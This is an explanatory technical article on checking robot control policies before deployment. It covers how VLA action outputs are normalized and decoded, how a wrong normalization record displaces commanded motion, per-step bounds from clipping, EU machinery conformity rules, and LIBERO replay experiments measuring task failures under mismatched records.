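# Static certification of robot control policies before rollout: what can be checked before a robot acts

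## From a trained model to a moving robot

Static certification of a robot control policy means establishing, before the robot moves, that the policy has a stated property. A policy is the rule that turns observations and instructions into robot actions. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers wrote that rule by hand, often as a fixed list of positions. Researchers now commonly train a neural network on recorded demonstrations instead, and test it with rollouts. In a rollout, the policy repeatedly acts and observes the result, either in a simulator or on a real arm. Rollouts take time, and on hardware a badly configured policy can break something in its first second. A static check needs no rollout because it works from what is already on disk, such as settings, recorded data, source code and the network's weights. A certificate is a checkable result from a static check that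 a stated property holds under stated assumptions.

The scope of a certificate depends on what counts as the policy. Developers usually share a trained network as a checkpoint, meaning the saved weights without the software and settings around them. The network's output goes through several conversions before it reaches the motors, and an error in any of them changes the robot's motion even though the checkpoint is unchanged. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) therefore defines the executable policy as the network together with its image and text processing, the format of its output, the conversion back to physical quantities and the conventions of the controller.

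### One action, step by step

A robot arm at a table with a bowl and a plate might be given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate". At each step the policy must produce seven numbers: three for the hand's translation, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*, write this action as (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δφ, Δθ, Δψ, g).

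A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to such actions. Software first resizes the image and sometimes crops it. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these to the size of the vectors that represent words. A language model then processes the image and instruction together, and a final component, the policy head, produces the action. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, treats the action much like text. It divides the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and predicts one bin per dimension, which the software decodes into a number. The VLAs Pi0 and GR00T-N1 produce continuous numbers directly.

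In both designs the output is normalized to a common scale and has no physical units, so one network can learn from robots and tasks whose movements differ in size. To reverse the normalization, the software looks up a normalization record, which contains statistics for each action dimension. The record is stored under a metadata key that typically names a dataset. The table shows the process for one action, using invented numbers.

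| Dimension | Network output | 1st to 99th percentile in the record | Decoded action | Command to the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.75 | −0.6 to 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.25 cm |
| Sideways | 0.50 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 cm |
| Up | 0.20 | −0.9 to 0.9 | −0.54 | −2.70 cm |
| Rotation about forward axis | 0.50 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 rad |
| Rotation about sideways axis | 0.50 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 rad |
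| Rotation about vertical axis | 0.60 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 rad (2.3°) |
| Gripper | 1 | exempt | 1 | close |

The converted forward movement is −0.6 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 0.45. The gripper value stays unchanged because the record includes a mask, a list of the dimensions to convert, and the gripper is not on it.

The controller rescales the decoded 0.45 a second time to get the distance in the last column. The documentation page *Composite Controllers* gives an example configuration for robosuite, a widely used manipulation simulator. In that configuration, the controller clips each input to between −1 and 1, then scales it so that 1 becomes a 5-centimeter translation or a 0.5-radian rotation. Other robots have different defaults.

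The action interface is the set of conventions that give the seven numbers their physical meaning, and few of these conventions can be read from the numbers themselves. The table uses Tai's scale, on which network outputs run from 0 to 1. If the decoding software assumed a scale from −1 to 1, an output of 0.75 would lie seven eighths of the way along the range, and the hand would move 3.1 centimeters forward. Some systems use 1 for an open gripper and others use it for a closed one. Frames of reference differ even within one simulator. In robosuite, the operational-space controller takes rotations about the axes of the room, while the inverse-kinematics controller takes them about the axes of the hand. If the gripper points straight down and the hand's third axis runs along the fingers, the same 0.04 radians turns the bowl in opposite directions under the two controllers.

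### Three normalizations

Quantile normalization, the kind in the table, decodes an output z as a = q01 + z(q99 − q01), where q01 and q99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded actions. Min-max normalization uses the smallest and largest recorded values instead. Z-score normalization uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ, with a = μ + σz, and has no endpoints. The choice matters most when the data contain outliers. One jerk of the demonstrator's hand can set the endpoint of a min-max range and squeeze all ordinary motion into a narrow band, whereas the quantile range leaves out the lowest and highest 1% of recorded values.

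Li and colleagues report that OpenVLA and CogACT use quantiles, Pi0 uses z-scores and GR00T-N1 uses min-max. Suppose the forward movements summarized in the table ranged from −0.9 to 1.0, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3. An output of 0.75 would then mean 2.25 centimeters under quantile decoding, 2.6 under min-max and 1.6 under z-score. All three methods are linear, so using the wrong record shifts and rescales the motion by an amount that can be calculated from the correct and wrong records alone.

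### From the command to the motors

The controller adds the commanded step to the hand's present pose and so obtains a target pose. In robosuite's operational-space controller, the joint torques τ for the translational part are

τ = JᵀΛ[k_p(p_d − p) − k_v v]

where p_d is the target position, p the present position and v the velocity. The gain k_p acts like the stiffness of a spring pulling the hand toward the target, and k_v damps the motion. Λ is the arm's effective inertia at the hand, and the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ converts a force at the hand into torques at the joints. Rotations work in the same way. ManiSkill's *Controllers / Action Spaces*, the documentation of another simulator, describes a different route: inverse kinematics first converts the hand's movement into target joint angles, and a controller at each joint drives the motor toward its angle.

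The arm may therefore not move the full 2.25 centimeters when commanded to. If the bowl is already pressing against the plate, the hand stays where it is and the controller turns the remaining error into force. With a higher gain, the same seven numbers produce a harder push, which is a reason to count controller gains as part of the executable policy.

### Targets, timing and chunks

The example action is relative, meaning that it gives a change from the present pose. An absolute action gives the destination, either as a hand pose or as a list of joint angles. Sending the example action twice moves the hand about 4.5 centimeters forward, while repeating an absolute target has no further effect once the arm has arrived. Relative actions do not depend on an agreed origin, but small errors can add up over a run. In robosuite, the true-or-false setting `control_delta` determines whether hand-pose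 commands are relative or absolute.

A relative action is a distance per step, so the speed it commands depends on the number of steps per second. In *How should 10 Hz GR00T relative actions be aligned*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the user chenjason7026 described a policy that issued 10 relative actions per second to a controller running at 30 ticks per second. The user asked whether to hold each action for three ticks, split it into three smaller ones or interpolate between target poses. If the controller applied the full 2.25 centimeters at every tick, the hand would move 6.75 centimeters. The user also worried that tuning a multiplier until the motion looked right would only hide the misinterpretation. Robosuite avoids the problem inside its own loop by holding one target fixed, typically for a twentieth or a thirtieth of a second, while it recomputes the torques several times.

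Large networks are often too slow to compute every action separately, so many VLAs predict an action chunk, a block of future actions, in one pass. Li and colleagues list chunks of 16 actions for CogACT, 50 for Pi0 and 64 for RDT-1B. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before the policy observes again. At 50 actions per second, Pi0's chunk covers one second. If the robot executes the whole chunk and the bowl slips at the third action, the robot still carries out the other 47 as planned. With a horizon of 10, the policy observes again after a fifth of a second, but the network has to run five times as often. Li and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which larger chunks increase speed but reduce fine control.

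The name of this setting does not always mean the same thing. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*, which documents a tool for running policies on real robots, has a field called `execution_horizon`, but it sets the number of steps to blend with the previous chunk. So two configuration files can have the same value for this field and still describe different behavior.

### LIBERO

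Much of the evidence on action interfaces comes from one simulated benchmark. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it on top of robosuite to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, recorded by teleoperation. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing at a time, and a further hundred tasks mix everything; Liu and colleagues split these into 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. Later VLA work, such as *Libra-VLA* (2026), describes the benchmark as four suites of ten:

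- **LIBERO-Spatial**: the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
- **LIBERO-Object**: the robot picks up a different object in each task, such as a ketchup bottle, and puts it in a basket.
- **LIBERO-Goal**: the objects and layout stay fixed and the goal changes. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists the instructions, which include turning on the stove, putting the wine bottle on the rack and the example above, putting the bowl on the plate.
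- **LIBERO-Long**: each task chains several movements, for instance placing two mugs on two different plates.

LIBERO defines success as a logical condition on the state of the scene. For the task of putting the bowl in the top drawer, the condition is that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it, and the simulation ends once both are true. The condition doesn't cover force or collisions, so a run that knocks over another object on the way to the drawer counts as a full success. A LIBERO success rate is therefore evidence about competence but only weak evidence about safety.

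### Four questions

People who call a robot policy "safe" may have any of four questions in mind:

- Is this the intended executable policy?
- Does a stated property hold for every allowed input?
- How often does the task succeed?
- Is the whole installation acceptably safe?

Engineers can check whether a deployment is the intended one largely by comparing records, without starting the robot. Tai counts two deployments as the same policy only if they issue the same distribution of physical actions for every possible history of observations. Testing every history is infeasible, but if each component matches, the actions must match too. Tai therefore proposes a manifest that records, among other things, the checkpoint's hash, the normalization key and a hash of the statistics behind it, the mask, the gripper convention, whether actions are absolute or relative, the control frequency, and how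 long the controller holds each action. For VLAs that predict chunks, it also records the chunk convention, image preprocessing, and camera orientation. The comparison depends on a correct record of what was intended. If the original developers stored the wrong statistics, a deployment that matches the record perfectly will reproduce their mistake.

Showing that a property holds for every allowed input requires a proof. The robosuite configuration above allows a very short one. Its controller clips inputs to between −1 and 1 and maps 1 to 5 centimeters, so no network's output can command a step of more than 5 centimeters along one axis, or about 8.7 centimeters in a straight line. This bound applies only to a single command, so it does not limit where the arm is after a hundred commands, and it holds only if the deployed controller loads those settings. It is much harder to bound the outputs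 of the network itself over a whole set of possible images.

Measuring a success rate, by contrast, requires trials, because the rate depends on how the network responds to situations created by its own earlier actions, and on friction and contact that no configuration file records. A policy with correct settings can still fail often. In Li and colleagues' 2025 industrial trials, a fine-tuned Pi0 succeeded at about 60% of simple grasping attempts, and its errors in precise placing reached 2.2 centimeters and 12.4 degrees.

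The safety of the installation also depends on things outside the policy, such as the tool in the gripper, the people nearby, the guards and the emergency stop. A movement of 2.25 centimeters is more dangerous when the gripper holds a knife than when it holds a sponge. Some of the safety assessment is done on paper, mainly the listing of hazards, but stopping distances and contact forces are measured on hardware.

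Tai says that passing a metadata check meets only one necessary condition for deployment. That seems right for deployment, but calling it necessary is slightly too strong if the concern is harm, since a wrong record might happen to shrink every movement and make the arm gentler than before. Such an error always breaks the link to earlier test evidence, because those tests were of a different executable policy. No static check on the interface is sufficient for safety, because a robot with correct settings will still carry out a bad decision by the network.

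### Certificates and conformity assessment

A technical certificate concerns one property, and anyone who has the files can recheck it, but it is not an official approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery defines conformity assessment as the legal process for demonstrating that a machine meets the applicable health and safety requirements. The process ends in a declaration for which the manufacturer takes responsibility. The manufacturer carries out the assessment alone for most machinery, but an independent notified body must take part for certain categories, including machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. A learned person detector that halts the arm has a safety function in this sense, but a VLA that only moves bowls does not.

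The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and exempts machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. The manufacturer's technical documentation must include a risk assessment, design drawings and the results of calculations, tests and inspections. Authorities can request the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data and how the manufacturer tested and validated it. A static certificate could be part of this documentation. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, a requirement closely related to the identity question.

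In July 2026 the European Union amended these rules. The Commission must now write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The law leaves most technical detail to standards, as EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025) explains. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the current edition in February 2025, and it is the first major revision since 2011, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and sets requirements for inherently safe design, risk reduction measures and information for use. In this part, ISO treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the hazards also depend on the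 tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Part 2 covers the finished application and the robot cell. Meeting an ISO standard creates a presumption of conformity with EU law only if the EU has also published a reference to the standard.

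## What the action metadata alone can prove

An assessment covers a robot only if the robot runs the policy that the assessors examined. Tai's June 2026 paper states this condition mathematically and shows how much of it an engineer can check from the action metadata, without running the network or a simulator.

### Executable equivalence

In symbols, Tai's executable policy is

Π = (f, I, Z, U_k, C)

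Here f is the network, I the image and text processor, Z the representation of normalized actions, U_k the unnormalizer selected by the metadata key k, and C the controller conventions. At time t the network receives the processed history of observations h_t and emits a normalized action z_t. The physical action is then

a_t = C(U_k(z_t)).

Two deployments are executable-equivalent if a_t has the same distribution in both for every possible history.

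Equal checkpoints do not imply equal policies. Suppose two deployments differ only in the metadata key. Given the same history, the network emits the same z in both. If the two metadata records map that z to different physical actions, the deployments behave differently at that history, so they are not equivalent. One such z is enough, provided the network can produce it. Tai concedes that the result is simple, but it means that the checkpoint's hash cannot serve as an identifier for the policy.

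Equivalence depends on the final action, so a difference in one component does not always break it. If one record decodes an output to 1.1 and another decodes it to 1.3, a controller that clips its input at 1 issues the same command for both. Tai therefore concludes that any nonzero difference breaks equivalence only where the controller conventions are injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different commands.

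Two papers on running VLAs faster, *FreeSpeed* (2026) and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), contain a real case of this kind. Both multiply the input and output limits of LIBERO's controller by 4, which leaves the movement per unit unchanged. For actions between −1 and 1, the modified controller issues the same commands as the original. Outside that range the two controllers differ, and when *FreeSpeed* doubled the speed by a fixed stride, 59.7% of actions exceeded the original limit.

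### The displacement caused by a wrong record

For one action dimension, let the intended record have its 1st percentile at L and a width W, the distance from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Let L′ and W′ be the corresponding values in the record that the software loaded by mistake. The same output z then decodes to two actions:

a = L + zW

a′ = L′ + zW′

Subtracting the first from the second gives the displacement:

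Δ = (L′ − L) + z(W′ − W)

This formula includes nothing about the network. If both masks exempt a dimension, both records return z unchanged and the displacement is zero. If only the intended record converts the dimension, the displacement is z − L − zW.

Suppose the intended percentiles are −0.5 and 0.7 and the substituted ones are −0.3 and 0.4. The widths are 1.2 and 0.7, so Δ = 0.2 − 0.5z.

| Output z | Intended action | Action under the wrong record | Displacement |
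|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

The displacement is zero at z = 0.4 and reaches its largest size, 0.3, at z = 1. Because it changes linearly with z, its largest size over any interval occurs at one of the ends. An engineer can therefore find the worst case from four numbers in the metadata, without any recorded actions.

It also helps to eliminate z and express the wrong action in terms of the intended one:

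a′ = L′ + (a − L)W′/W

In the example this is roughly a′ = 0.583a − 0.008. Using the wrong record shrinks every movement to 58% of its intended size and adds a small negative offset. When the intended action is a = 0, which should hold the robot still, the command sent is −0.008 at every step.

Even such a small offset can change how the controller behaves. RoboVerse, which reimplemented robosuite's hand-pose controller for another simulation framework, documents that robosuite updates its orientation goal only when the rotation command is nonzero. A command of exactly zero keeps the old goal, while −0.008 sets a new goal starting from the hand's current orientation. The controller's response therefore depends on earlier commands, which the formula a_t = C(U_k(z_t)) leaves out.

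The same algebra works for the other two normalizations. For min-max records, the smallest and largest values replace the percentiles. For z-score records, the displacement is (μ′ − μ) + z(σ′ − σ). Because z has no fixed range, the displacement has no worst case unless the standard deviations are equal. The *dataset statistics* file of Octo, an open-source robot policy, holds records for many datasets. The record for the Austin BUDS dataset has a mean and standard deviation of zero for all three rotations. Selecting that record for a task that needs the wrist to turn would make z-score decoding convert every rotation output to zero.

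### The range of the network's output

Tai's formula takes z to run from 0 to 1 and calls this decoding rule OpenVLA-style. OpenVLA's released code actually uses a scale from −1 to 1. It decodes with

a = L + ½(z + 1)W

and Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, a study of action normalization for robots that learn one task after another, write the same rule apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On this scale the displacement becomes

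Δ = (L′ − L) + ½(z + 1)(W′ − W).

The worked example becomes Δ = −0.05 − 0.25z, which is zero at z = −0.2 and again largest in magnitude at z = 1. The physical displacements are the same as before because only the convention for labeling the outputs has changed. Mixing the two conventions causes errors. For example, putting an OpenVLA output of −1 into the unconverted formula gives a displacement of 0.7 instead of the true 0.2.

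Tai's published drift figures do not depend on this choice. They start from recorded physical actions, which the software normalizes and then decodes, so the intermediate scale cancels out.

### The ExecSpec verifier

Tai's verifier, ExecSpec, applies the displacement formula to a calibration set, a sample of recorded actions. It needs the intended record, the candidate record and the sample, and it proceeds in five steps:

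1. Normalize the recorded actions with the intended record.
2. Decode the results with both records.
3. For each action, compute the drift d, the Euclidean distance between the two decoded actions.
4. Report the mean and quantiles of the drift, and the share of actions whose drift reaches each chosen threshold.
5. Report any mismatch between the masks, any displacement of the gripper value, and the dimensions that contribute most.

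For a sample of n actions, the mean measure is Γ = (1/n) Σ d(z_j). The tail measure Γ_τ is the fraction of actions with d(z_j) ≥ τ.

The map from intended to wrong actions is exact, but both measures depend on the sample. In the worked dimension, a sample with every output at 0.4 has a mean drift of 0, outputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 give 0.13, and outputs all at 1 give 0.3. The same pair of records can therefore produce different figures for a task with slow, careful movements and a task with long reaches. Drift in the sample can also exceed the worst case for the 0-to-1 range, because 2% of the recorded values lie outside the percentiles. A recorded action of 0.94 normalizes to z = 1.2, and its displacement is −0.4 unless the software clips it first.

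Tai computed these measures for records that a developer could plausibly confuse, since they all came from the same LIBERO workflow. On LIBERO-Spatial, the mean drift was 0.178 with the record for LIBERO-Goal and 0.172 with the record for LIBERO-Long. The order reverses on the tail measure at 0.2, which is 13.5% of actions for the Goal record and 31.2% for the Long record. Someone who looked only at the mean would have judged the Goal record more disruptive, which is wrong if what matters is how often an action is badly off.

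Whether a drift harms the task depends on the margin, which Tai defines as the distance from a successful action to the nearest action that would make the task fail. A drift smaller than the margin cannot make that single action fail, while a larger one may or may not, depending on its direction. This definition therefore makes it easier to prove a drift harmless than harmful, but nobody knows the margins at deployment, and one harmless displacement is little evidence that a hundred in a row would be harmless. Tai tested the consequences by replaying recorded actions in simulation, where most of the substitutions made nearly every run fail.

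### Drift in centimeters and degrees

Converting the drift figures to physical units requires the controller's scale. *FreeSpeed* reports that LIBERO keeps the scale of 5 centimeters or 0.5 radians per unit. *PhaseLoRA* (2026), which fine-tunes a VLA on LIBERO, confirms that decoded actions enter the controller in these units. A drift of 0.2 on a single axis is therefore 1 centimeter of commanded translation or 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) of commanded rotation.

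A drift of 0.2 spread over several axes has no single physical equivalent, because the Euclidean distance combines translations and rotations. Under LIBERO's scales, half a radian counts the same as 5 centimeters, which is how far it moves a point 10 centimeters from the center of rotation. The measure therefore understates rotation errors for a longer tool and overstates them for a shorter one. The per-axis figures avoid this problem, and the table converts two of them, the mean absolute displacements along and about the vertical axis.

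| Suite | Record used by mistake | Mean drift | Actions with drift of at least 0.2 | Vertical displacement per command | Rotation about the vertical per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Spatial | 0.152 | 8.9% | under 0.1 mm | 3.1° |
| Goal | Long | 0.199 | 43.5% | 5.5 mm | 3.2° |
| Goal | Mixed | 0.132 | 0.3% | under 0.1 mm | 2.2° |
| Spatial | Goal | 0.178 | 13.5% | under 0.1 mm | 4.0° |
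| Spatial | Long | 0.172 | 31.2% | 5.6 mm | 1.5° |
| Spatial | Mixed | 0.113 | 1.7% | under 0.1 mm | 2.1° |

Almost all the vertical errors come from the Long record. The other three records evidently have nearly the same vertical statistics, so using one in place of another mostly turns the hand and shifts it sideways.

The conversion holds for only one controller. BEHAVIOR's *osc controller*, the source code for the same type of controller in another simulator, sets the default translation scale to 0.2, so the same drift of 0.2 would be 4 centimeters. The rotation scale is 1.0 in Deoxys, a library of robot controllers, compared with 0.5 in LIBERO. Tai treats the threshold of 0.2 as a reporting scale, not a safety limit.

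These are also all commanded distances, and the hand usually moves less. *RESETTLE* (2026), a method for recovering from failing robot actions, calibrates LIBERO's translation at 1.05 to 1.22 centimeters per unit of command, against the nominal 5. The control law explains most of the gap. With the gain of 150 in robosuite's example configuration and critical damping, a hand under a constant full command levels off at about 0.27 meters per second, so it moves about 1.3 centimeters in the twentieth of a second before the next command. On *RESETTLE*'s calibration, a drift of 0.2 along one axis shifts the hand by a little over 2 millimeters per step.

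Over n steps of relative actions, the summed commands in one dimension differ by n(L′ − L) + (W′ − W)Σz. In the worked example, a policy that holds z at 1 for 20 steps, or one second, falls short by 6 units of command, or about 6 to 7 centimeters of actual travel. If z averages 0.4 instead, the errors cancel, even though most of the individual actions were wrong. ExecSpec's per-axis figures discard the sign of the displacement, so a reader cannot use them to tell these two cases apart. Reporting the signed mean as well would fix this with no extra work.

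### Sign flips, swapped axes, units and frames

A wrong normalization record stretches and shifts each dimension separately. Many other interface errors are also linear, but some of them mix dimensions. In general the controller receives a′ = Ma + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector, and the displacement is (M − 1)a + b, with 1 standing for the identity matrix. For a translation of x forward, y sideways and u upward, the common errors are:

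| Error | Controller receives | Size of the displacement | No effect when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward sign flipped | (−x, y, u) | 2\|x\| | x = 0 |
| Forward and sideways swapped | (y, x, u) | √2 \|x − y\| | x = y |
| Units wrong by a factor s | (sx, sy, su) | \|s − 1\| √(x² + y² + u²) | the hand is at rest |
| Frame turned by θ about the vertical | x and y turned by θ | 2 sin(θ/2) √(x² + y²) | the motion is vertical |

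All four rows have b = 0, so a command to stay still is unchanged. A quick test in which the robot holds its position would reveal none of these errors. A test that commands the robot to move straight up would reveal only the third.

When several errors occur together, their matrices multiply, and sometimes the errors cancel, as two sign flips on the same axis do. Swapping two axes and flipping one sign rotates the frame by 90 degrees, which could undo an opposite 90-degree error elsewhere. Comparing conventions one at a time would then report several faults in a robot that moves correctly, so an engineer should multiply the matrices before judging the result.

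The gripper is an example of a sign flip. According to its dataset card, *libero_goal_no_noops_lerobot*, a converted version of the LIBERO-Goal recordings, stores a closed gripper as 0 and an open one as 1. In robosuite, negative commands open the gripper and positive ones close it, according to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026). The correct conversion of a stored value g is 1 − 2g. Software that only rescales the value, with 2g − 1, opens the gripper whenever it should close, an error of 2 and the largest possible on the −1 to 1 scale. The mask exempts the gripper, so all of Tai's substitutions show zero drift on it, and comparing percentiles would never expose this error.

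Some errors cannot be described by one fixed matrix. If the software confuses rotations about the room's axes with rotations about the hand's axes, M depends on the hand's orientation at that moment, so the calculation requires recorded poses as well as metadata. Confusing hand poses with joint angles is worse, because the relation between them is nonlinear. Both kinds of controller have been used on LIBERO. The default takes hand poses, but *SkillWeaver* (2026), a system for generating robot training data, replaced it with one that takes absolute joint angles.

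No formula based on action metadata can predict the effect of errors in a policy's inputs. For example, the same LIBERO-Goal dataset card warns that the stored camera images are mirrored, and that users must flip them back but leave the actions unchanged. If they forget, the network receives mirrored images, and the resulting actions depend on how it processes them.

### Bounds that hold for any network

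Metadata can also prove limits on the commands without any comparison to an intended record. If z is certain to lie between 0 and 1, the decoded action must lie between L and L + W, whatever the network does. OpenVLA always meets this condition because its software converts every token the model emits into the center of a bin between −1 and 1, assigning tokens that fall outside the bins to the nearest end. In the worked dimension, with LIBERO's scale, a command must therefore lie between −2.5 and 3.5 centimeters. This range is narrower than the controller's own limit of 5 centimeters in either direction, and it would hold even if the network were untrained or someone had tampered with it. If the wrong record were loaded, the command would still be bounded, but between −1.5 and 2 centimeters.

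Networks that output continuous numbers have no such built-in range. Hong and colleagues' decoding rule is linear and does not clip, so an unbounded output gives an unbounded result. On the 0-to-1 scale, an output of 3 in the example dimension decodes to 3.1, or 15.5 centimeters if nothing downstream limits it.

Clipping at any later stage restores a bound. *Same Path, Less Time* describes policies that clip each action to between −1 and 1 after unnormalization, and the robosuite function `scale_action` clips again. With the controller's limits multiplied by 4, the guaranteed maximum is 20 centimeters per axis. The largest action component that *FreeSpeed* reports with these limits is 1.52, or 7.6 centimeters, but this doesn't guarantee that later actions will stay below that value. The proof also requires the output to be a number, because common clipping functions leave the error value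 "not a number" unchanged.

*FreeSpeed* points out that clipping can change the direction of a movement as well as its length, because the controller clips each dimension separately. A command of 1.5 forward and 0.5 sideways becomes 1 forward and 0.5 sideways, which turns the path by about 8 degrees. The clipped command is within bounds, but it may send the robot toward something that the original would have missed.

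Over a whole episode, a per-step limit allows far more total travel than the arm's reach. *Same Path, Less Time* lists LIBERO's episode limits as 280 steps for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. At 5 centimeters per step, the bound allows 14 meters of travel along one axis in the shortest episodes and 26 meters in the longest. The Franka Panda arm used in LIBERO reaches about 85 centimeters, and the bound allows that much travel in 17 steps, less than a second at LIBERO's 20 steps per second. With the scale measured in *RESETTLE*, the 14 meters falls to about 3, still several times the arm's reach. The per-step bound is more useful as a limit on speed. At 20 steps per second, it caps the commanded speed at 1 meter per second along each axis.

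To bound the position itself, the controller has to limit the target pose as well as the step. *GOTT* (2026), a method for manipulating objects with many-fingered hands, does both. Its controller clips each action, scales it to at most 8 millimeters of translation per step, adds it to the previous target and clamps the sum to the physical limits, so the target stays within those limits after any number of steps. A single action can command the fingers through their full range, so the clamp is the only safeguard there. BEHAVIOR's controller has an optional workspace limiter, which is off by default. Even with a clamp, the proof covers only the target. The arm can overshoot it, and the clamp does not protect an object or a person's hand inside the permitted region.

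### Whether comparing hashes would suffice

An obvious objection to ExecSpec is that it is needlessly elaborate, because comparing two cryptographic hashes is quick and needs no calibration actions. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that, for practical purposes, changes whenever the file does. Tai's proposed manifest includes a hash of the statistics record. If only the exact approved configuration may be deployed, comparing hashes is enough to check this, and the displacement formula adds nothing to that decision.

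The hash must cover the selected record, not just the file that contains it. Octo's statistics file holds records for many datasets, and OpenVLA stores its records together in the model's configuration. If a developer selects the wrong key, which is the error Tai studies, the file's hash still matches the approved one. The comparison must also cover the decoding code, because the same record gives different actions on a 0-to-1 scale than on a −1-to-1 scale.

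A hash mismatch, however, may not matter. Reordering the fields or rounding the eighth decimal place changes the hash but barely affects the robot's behavior. The same is true of correcting the number of trajectories, which Octo's file stores next to the action statistics. The modified controller limits in *FreeSpeed* and *Same Path, Less Time* would also fail a hash comparison, although they have no effect on actions within the usual range. If routine edits cause mismatches every week, people will learn to ignore them.

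The displacement separates these cases. If two quantile records have the same mask and the calibration set contains at least two different values in each dimension, the displacement detects every difference that can affect decoding, because a straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. It also gives the size and axis of the difference. For the LIBERO records above, hashes would show only that all four differ, while the displacement shows that the Long record is the one that moves the hand up or down by half a centimeter per command. It is sensible to compare hashes of the selected records first and compute the displacement if they differ.

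Both methods need an intended record that someone has reason to trust. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* warns users of the VLA MolmoAct2 not to replace the model's released statistics with the approximate percentiles stored alongside the LIBERO dataset, because the values differ. Both records describe LIBERO demonstrations, and neither is corrupt. For a trained checkpoint, the intended record is the one used in training, even if another describes the data more accurately. If that record is lost, an engineer has to infer the conventions from recorded motion.

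## Experiments that change the interface and hold the model fixed

The displacement formula gives the size of an interface error, but it can't predict whether the robot will still put the bowl on the plate. Several research groups have tested whether robots still complete their tasks when one part of the interface or the hardware changes and the model stays the same. All of these experiments ran in simulation, on LIBERO.

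### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong record

Tai replayed human demonstrations from LIBERO, 30 per suite, instead of running a network. Tai normalized each action with the intended record, decoded it with either that record or a different one, and replayed the result from the demonstration's starting state. The normalized actions, starting state and task stayed the same, and a replay uses no images or instructions, so only the record used for decoding could change the outcome.

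Replays on LIBERO sometimes fail even with the right actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) replayed all 500 demonstrations in each suite and had to discard 68 from Spatial, 46 from Object, 72 from Goal and 121 from Long. Tai therefore kept only demonstrations that succeed when decoded with the intended record, which left 26 for Spatial, 28 for Object, 28 for Goal and 23 for Long. The table shows how many of these still succeeded when decoded with each wrong record, with the mean drift in brackets.

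| Demonstrations | Intended record | Goal record | Spatial record | Long record | Mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28/28 | – | 8/28 (0.151) | 2/28 (0.202) | 5/28 (0.132) |
| Spatial | 26/26 | 4/26 (0.179) | – | 0/26 (0.173) | 3/26 (0.114) |
| Object | 28/28 | 0/28 (0.264) | 0/28 (0.158) | 0/28 (0.179) | 0/28 (0.147) |
| Long | 23/23 | 0/23 (0.197) | 0/23 (0.159) | – | 1/23 (0.136) |

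Over all 13 substitutions, 23 of 343 replays succeeded, or about 7%. The Object row does not represent a mistake with any particular checkpoint, because Tai had no released record for that suite and computed the intended record from the suite's own actions.

Tai also moved from the right record to the wrong one in steps by blending their percentiles. Decoding is linear, so a blend with 25% weight on the wrong record has a quarter of the full drift.

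| Demonstrations | Wrong record | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Spatial | 28 | 22 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| Goal | Long | 28 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal | Mixed | 28 | 20 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Spatial | Goal | 26 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Spatial | Long | 26 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial | Mixed | 26 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A quarter of the Long record made 17 of the 26 Spatial demonstrations fail, at a mean drift of 0.043. The vertical part of that error averages about 0.028 units per command, which is 0.3 millimeters of real movement on *RESETTLE*'s calibration. If the error always pointed the same way, it would total 3 centimeters after 100 commands, enough to miss the rim of a bowl. Larger errors sometimes caused fewer failures. With the Long record on Goal, every replay failed at 75%, but two succeeded at 100%. Tai attributes such reversals to the details of contact and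 the controller's response.

### Other explanations for the failures

To check whether the replay code itself caused the failures, Tai replaced the intended record with itself, which produced no drift and no failures in any of the 28 Goal demonstrations. This also means the replays are repeatable, so the failures were not demonstrations that had passed the first time by luck. Normalizing and decoding the actions does little harm either. The raw recorded actions succeeded on 27 of the 30 Goal demonstrations, and the normalized and decoded actions succeeded on 28.

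Another possible cause was the filtering of no-ops, which are actions with almost no movement and no change in the gripper. *OpenVLA* explains that a model trained on these pauses learns to copy them and can freeze permanently. In a replay, they matter because a wrong record can turn each pause into a small movement. With the filter switched off, replays on Goal with the three wrong records still had 8, 2 and 5 successes.

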